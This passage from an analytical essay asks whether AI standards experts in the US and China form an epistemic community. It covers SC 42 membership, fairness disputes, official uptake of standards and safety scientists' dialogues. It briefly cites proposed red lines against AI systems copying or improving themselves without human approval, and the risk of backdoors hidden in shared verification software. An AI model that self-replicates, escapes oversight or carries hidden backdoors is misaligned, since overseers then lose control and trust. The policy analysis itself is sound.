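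In the standards game from earlier, China preferred the American-favoured standard to none as long as k, its concern about the gap in gains, was below 1/2. Suppose experts convince both governments that having no common standard is worth 0 to each, not 1. China now accepts the deal if 2 − 2k is greater than 0, so the threshold rises to 1. The experts have made agreement easier without changing either country's concern about the gap. They have not settled whose draft should win, however, because the Chinese-favoured standard has become equally acceptable to the United States.

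Sebenius's version improves the theory more than it weakens it. It explains why a correct and united group of experts can still lose, and it leads researchers to look for who could have blocked them. But it also makes an epistemic community less distinctive. If the community's influence depends on finding allies and making deals, researchers must show that its knowledge persuaded someone and that its members did more than bargain well.

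### Rival experts and public quarrels

Some American strategists thought that a nuclear war could be fought and won, and they advised the same governments as the arms controllers. Haas concedes that when experts split into factions, political considerations tend to decide whose advice prevails. A leader can then choose an expert in much the same way as a policy, and we again have to ask what governments already wanted.

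Adler found that a community can survive a fair amount of disagreement. The arms controllers were several factions with common ground against their opponents. Some scientists would have preferred disarmament but supported arms control as a temporary measure. Allowing for such disagreement makes the theory more realistic but also easier to misapply, because if factions with different final aims count as one community, a researcher could apply the label to almost any successful alliance of experts.

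Experts' influence may also fade when a subject becomes politically important. In the special issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar economy. Haas concluded from this case that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political disputes. He also reports earlier research finding that direct contacts between officials of different governments weakened as their subjects attracted more attention. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s, describes programmes that often faltered despite support from scientists and strategists. Observers have usually blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

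The ABM Treaty is a counterexample, since nuclear strategy was political from the beginning. Experts may be able to influence a politicised subject while leaders are still unsure what to do, but lose influence when leaders think they know. That would reconcile these cases and fit Haas's emphasis on uncertainty. If so, growing attention to AI could help experts or sideline them, depending on whether politicians have made up their minds.

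### What Cross would change

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had hardly developed since the special issue. Most researchers had looked only at scientists, usually one case at a time. Haas had never limited the definition to scientists, and the special issue included economists and engineers. Single-case studies also tend to cover successes, because expert groups that were ignored leave less to study.

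Cross argues for studying a wider range of professionals, including diplomats and military officers who work inside government. This is useful in practice because it is often difficult to distinguish a government from its advisers. Cross also gives more weight to a community's internal cohesion, so a close network should be more persuasive than a loose one. Cohesion depends on such things as how members are trained, how often they meet and whether they share professional norms.

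Her version suits standards work in some ways, because a committee expert may be an official, a company engineer or an academic, and researchers can count meetings more easily than they can measure beliefs. Relying on meeting counts is risky, though, because frequent meetings might produce a polite and efficient committee whose members have no policy aim beyond finishing the document. Cohesion can strengthen an epistemic community, but Haas's definition still requires shared beliefs.

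### What the theory predicts for AI standards

If an epistemic community has formed around AI standards, American and Chinese experts will give similar accounts of how AI systems cause harm, which safeguards work and what evidence would show it, and they will want similar things from policy. Their disagreements will follow discipline or school of thought more closely than nationality. Researchers could check this by adding questions about beliefs to the survey of trust suggested earlier. Experts who shared only their methods would be a profession, and if they agreed only on the value of selling into each other's markets, shared interest would explain their cooperation.

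The best way to distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group would be to see how experts respond to unwelcome evidence. Suppose a study found that a safety test in a draft standard did not predict which systems failed. Members of an epistemic community should abandon the test, even if their employers had already paid for the equipment to run it, whereas an interest group would defend it.

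The theory also predicts that governments will turn to these experts when officials are uncertain, above all after a shock. The alarm over the Mythos model in 2026 is the kind of shock Haas had in mind. To test the prediction, researchers would need to find out whom officials consulted in the following months and whether the advice changed what the officials asked for. Officials could just as easily have turned to the companies that build the models, or to security advisers with very different beliefs. In either case, the theory might still hold for experts in general but not for those who write standards.

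Finally, policies in the two countries should converge on what the experts recommend. This should happen after members of the community gain advisory or official posts, and it should happen less in countries where they hold none. Similar policies alone would be weak evidence of the experts' influence, because two regulators may copy the same European law or respond to the same complaints from exporters.

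Persuasion is harder to observe in China. Experts at its ministry-run institutes have easier access to officials than an engineer at an American software company does, but when such an expert and the ministry agree, an outsider cannot easily tell who convinced whom. Dated documents would help, because an expert who argued for a measure in a technical paper two years before the ministry adopted it is more likely to have influenced the decision than one who praised it afterwards.

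Adler's case suggests a less demanding version of these predictions, in which the two countries have separate communities and an idea passes from one to the other. It might appear first in American research, then in an SC 42 draft, then in articles by Chinese experts and finally in Chinese regulations, or the reverse. A researcher could trace a causal claim through these documents and check whether the people who passed it on had worked on the committee.

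## Whether AI standards experts form an epistemic community

The experts who write AI standards share a vocabulary and some methods, but they show little sign of sharing the values and policy aim that Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires. AI safety scientists, who mostly meet outside the committees, fit the definition better, though the standards experts have a more reliable way to get their ideas into official rules.

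### Who writes the standards

ISO and IEC do not publish a breakdown of their experts by employer. The nearest count covers JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 committee members, mostly through LinkedIn. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The European Commission put the full membership at more than 200, and consultants have more reason than most to advertise their committee work, so the combined share of companies and consultancies may be lower across the whole committee.

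SC 42 is probably more corporate than this. People who had worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nearly everyone at the international level came from large technology companies. SC 42's chair was by then a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and its convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia.

The American mirror committee is more mixed. A list that INCITS posted around 2024 includes Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, but also the tractor maker John Deere, the health company Kaiser Permanente and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. NIST, the State Department and the National Security Agency took part, as did Futurewei, Huawei's American subsidiary. The list is evidently incomplete, because it omits Google, although a Google employee was the committee's vice chair.

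In China, an official of the industry ministry chairs SAC/TC28, the parent of the mirror committee for AI. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists one vice chairman from the Central Military Commission and another from the agency that oversees the defence industry. These people supervise the work and probably write few drafts. Still, security organisations are close to the AI standards experts in both countries, and they were not close to the Mediterranean ecologists.

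Nobody has published a count of SC 42 experts from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. China's large AI companies are well represented in domestic standards work. The industry ministry's own 41-member AI standards committee, set up in 2024, included people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Experts interviewed for an Oxford study in 2025 described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards bodies. OpenAI now says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it participates in SC 42, but not how many people it sends or what they work on.

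Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, wrote that SC 42's members "mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI". These members are national bodies such as ANSI and SAC, which Fort was comparing with the government institutes that test advanced models. The remark still holds for the national bodies, since they handle standards for everything from screws to software, but it is not a finding about the 800 or so individual experts.

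Fort worried that national bodies without their own expertise would depend on companies for advice, and suggested that the safety institutes advise those bodies and nominate experts to the working groups. An institute would normally join SC 42 through its national body, and NIST, which houses the American institute, already sits on the INCITS committee. The absence of safety institutes from ISO's list of outside organisations for SC 42 is therefore weak evidence that they do not take part.

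### What 50 interviews found

The Oxford study, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), is the best evidence on how these experts see their own work. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people with experience of AI standards. They deliberately included people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people from competing organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use the standards. They used fairness in large language models as their case and did not set out to compare American and Chinese experts.

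Interviewees thought established procedures gave the international bodies a strong reputation with governments and industry. They were less happy about participation. SC 42 has members from every region, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had known. But civil society groups, small companies and developing countries often lack the time and money to participate much. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

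Large companies can also place employees in several national committees. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of watching people from seven countries express similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". This makes an epistemic community hard to identify, because experts from different countries may agree only because they work for the same company.

Another complaint was that attempts to include more people had slowed an already slow process, because new arrivals reopened subjects on which the group had nearly agreed.

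Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, and leave the "leading edge" to faster organisations. They base this on what a standard can do. A standard that fixes the size and strength of a shipping container gives a manufacturer all the information it needs. A standard on evaluating AI models can set out a sensible process, but somebody must also supply the tests and replace them as models improve. SC 42 could write the process, and a body such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium, could supply the tests.

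They considered whether newer organisations should replace ISO, as the IETF did for internet standards, and decided against it. Internet companies had to agree on protocols because their products would not work otherwise. A biased model works well enough for the company that sells it, and the harm falls on other people, so companies have less reason to write strict rules without outside pressure. ISO and IEC can supply some of that pressure through their links to regulators and certifiers.

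Waiting until a problem is well understood makes sense for a slow committee, but it gives standards experts almost the opposite role to the one in Haas's theory, which depends on leaders' uncertainty. Experts who wait that long will usually arrive after the government has decided.

Standards bodies are not entirely following this advice. In June 2026 INCITS began work on a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons (ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The director of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading laboratories' industry body, publicly supported the project. The framework may describe a process and leave the tests to others, as the Oxford researchers recommend, but it is still a standards project about frontier AI.

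### An agreed vocabulary and a disputed word

SC 42's experts have agreed on what many AI terms mean. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines the field's basic terms and concepts so that other standards can use them, and SC 42 is updating it for advanced AI. Hundreds of people from rival countries and companies could not draft much together without such a document. But they can share a vocabulary without sharing values.

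ISO/IEC 22989 also covers bias and fairness, but fairness has been much harder to turn into a requirement. According to Roberts and Ziosi, SC 42's 2021 report on bias (ISO/IEC TR 24027) treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not address fairness directly.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer's own assessment finds 60 of the men and 40 of the women qualified. An AI system that selects exactly those 100 people is perfectly accurate by that assessment. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate of 40 per cent is only about 67 per cent of the men's rate of 60 per cent, so the system fails the test. Someone who thinks fairness means accuracy will approve the system, while someone who thinks it means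 similar outcomes will object. They agree on all the numbers, so more testing will not settle their disagreement.

Legal differences add to the difficulty. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer. But some questioned whether a committee could standardise fairness across countries with different values and laws, while others thought it could offer technical guidance without taking an ethical position. SC 42 has mostly offered guidance of this kind. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that ISO and IEC have confined ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports, which contain no requirements.

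The experts therefore seem to share few principled beliefs beyond a general preference for trustworthy AI. The recorded arguments about fairness do not set Americans against Chinese, but this may be because SC 42 has avoided the part of the subject that would require them to take sides.

### Causes, tests and aims

The experts come closer to meeting Haas's second criterion, shared causal beliefs, for older kinds of AI. Researchers understand fairly well how a system that sorts job applicants becomes biased. They can rebalance the data, adjust the training or correct the output, and SC 42 has published a specification on such methods. Bias is harder to address in large language models because they produce text, other companies build products on them, and their developers update them often. Interviewees saw much less agreement on how to find and treat it.

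Shared tests of validity are beginning to appear. Two parts of SC 42's series on testing AI cite benchmarks from MLCommons as examples of standardised methods. Another part, ISO/IEC 42119-8, will cover benchmark quality and red teaming. Its editor is James Gealy, a former spacecraft test engineer who now works for SaferAI, a French organisation concerned with AI risk, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026).

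This project could provide the test of unwelcome evidence suggested earlier, because MLCommons engineers are contributing to a standard that people may use to judge MLCommons benchmarks.

The case is weakest on the fourth criterion, a common policy enterprise. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had lobbied to keep many international texts as recommendations, since requirements cost them money. The two committees also disagreed about how to define "risk". ISO's definition lets a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said that nobody had challenged ISO's definition in SC 42 until the European committee had to write standards for a law.

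So even an agreed definition may hide a disagreement that nobody has yet had reason to raise. The dispute cut across the US-China rivalry, as Haas's theory predicts for a transnational community. But it divided companies from people responsible for making a law work, rather than one school of thought from another.

On balance, SC 42's experts look like an emerging profession that contains several interest groups. No one has surveyed their beliefs, and a smaller group within the committee could still meet all four criteria for an epistemic community.

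### Official use of SC 42's work

If a community influences policy, its influence should be visible in laws, purchasing rules and official guidance. The European Union is a well-documented case of partial uptake. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was preparing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Yet the European Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act, partly because the two define risk differently. Disagreement over whether to use the standard delayed European work on quality management by more than a year.

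The American government has a working group that coordinates its agencies' work on AI standards. NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*, updated in November 2026, tells the group to share government positions on draft standards and to help agencies use standards in policy. The group must meet at least three times a year, and its charter expires after three years unless its parent committee renews it. This gives SC 42's American experts a regular route to officials, although the charter does not show that any agency has acted on a particular standard.

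In China, SC 42's work can reach regulators through national standards, which official bodies supervise from the start. The Alibaba Cloud experts who planned to adapt SC 42's guide on generative AI were using the committee's work selectively. Regulators could also use an SC 42 text selectively, without citing it.

To measure uptake, researchers would need to search both countries' regulations, procurement contracts and official guides for SC 42 standards by number, then compare the wording of documents that cite none with the standards themselves. They would need to count mandatory references separately from mentions in reading lists. They would also need to check whether governments had influenced SC 42. NIST, for example, prepares early "zero drafts" with outside contributors and offers them to standards bodies, so a later match between an American guide and an SC 42 standard might only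 show that NIST had supplied the text.

### Scientists who meet outside the committees

AI safety scientists are a second candidate for an epistemic community. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together prominent Chinese and Western researchers, who publish joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

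Those statements show most of what Haas required of an epistemic community. The signatories want to prevent a catastrophe, agree on several ways AI could cause one, and ask governments to act. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 adds a shared research agenda. More than 100 contributors from 11 countries, including the United States and China, divided the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. Experts can agree more easily on what to study than on what governments should do, so the red lines are better evidence of a common policy aim.

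But organisers choose whom to invite to such meetings, and researchers who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to sign a statement about catastrophe. The dialogues show that a transnational group with shared beliefs exists, but not that most AI researchers in either country agree with it.

Co-authorship is a fair sign that researchers share tests of validity, because people who write a paper together must agree on what its evidence supports, but it is little evidence that they agree on policy. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data.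 However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and the figures end just as the United States began restricting chip sales.

### Where rivals could cooperate safely

Bucknall and colleagues mainly asked which kinds of safety research the United States and China could share without undue risk. They considered four dangers. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then assessed four areas of research for these dangers.

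| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn about sensitive hardware; a backdoor could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments or companies could bend the process to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could misuse the computers or tamper with them |
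| Evaluation | Joint tests for dangerous capabilities | Methods that draw out a model's best performance could help a rival improve its own |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols more suitable than the other two areas. Verification can often be limited to claims that both sides already know about, and protocols mostly write down existing knowledge. The researchers did not rule out the other two areas, since sharing a benchmark for false or biased answers is far less risky than testing each other's models for skill at cyberattacks.

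These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and the study weighs the risks of cooperation but does not compare the benefits. All its authors worked at Western institutions, so Chinese researchers might rank the dangers differently. For instance, they may worry more about inspections if the inspectors come from the country that restricts their access to chips.

The study's category of protocols includes standardisation, so safety researchers independently arrived at the kind of work SC 42 does. They also recommended a common definition of an AI incident more than a year before the two governments agreed to report incidents but published no definition. Because the recommendation has a known date, a researcher could try to trace it into the negotiations, but nothing so far shows that the negotiators read it.

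### Beliefs on one side, a route on the other

The safety scientists who take part in the dialogues fit Haas's definition better than the standards experts do. Their values and policy aims are explicit, and they have published causal claims, so others can check whether they later defend or abandon those claims. However, their access to power is less regular than the standards experts'. Governments can ignore a joint statement, and the International AI Safety Report, to which 30 countries including the United States and China contributed, reviews evidence but binds no one. Still, by taking part in the report, governments gave the scientists more access than most academics ever have.

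Standards experts already hold the kind of institutional posts that Haas thought lasting influence required, and regulators may cite what they write. But the experts don't agree on what policy should achieve.

The two groups have started to overlap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares the laboratories' safety policies with international standards on risk, has authors from the Safe AI Forum, MLCommons and Canada's national standards body. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is on the INCITS list. Gealy, who edits the benchmark standard, also leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. If it becomes a full project, the American and Chinese comments on its drafts would show whether the scientists' beliefs can persist in a committee where most people have products to sell.
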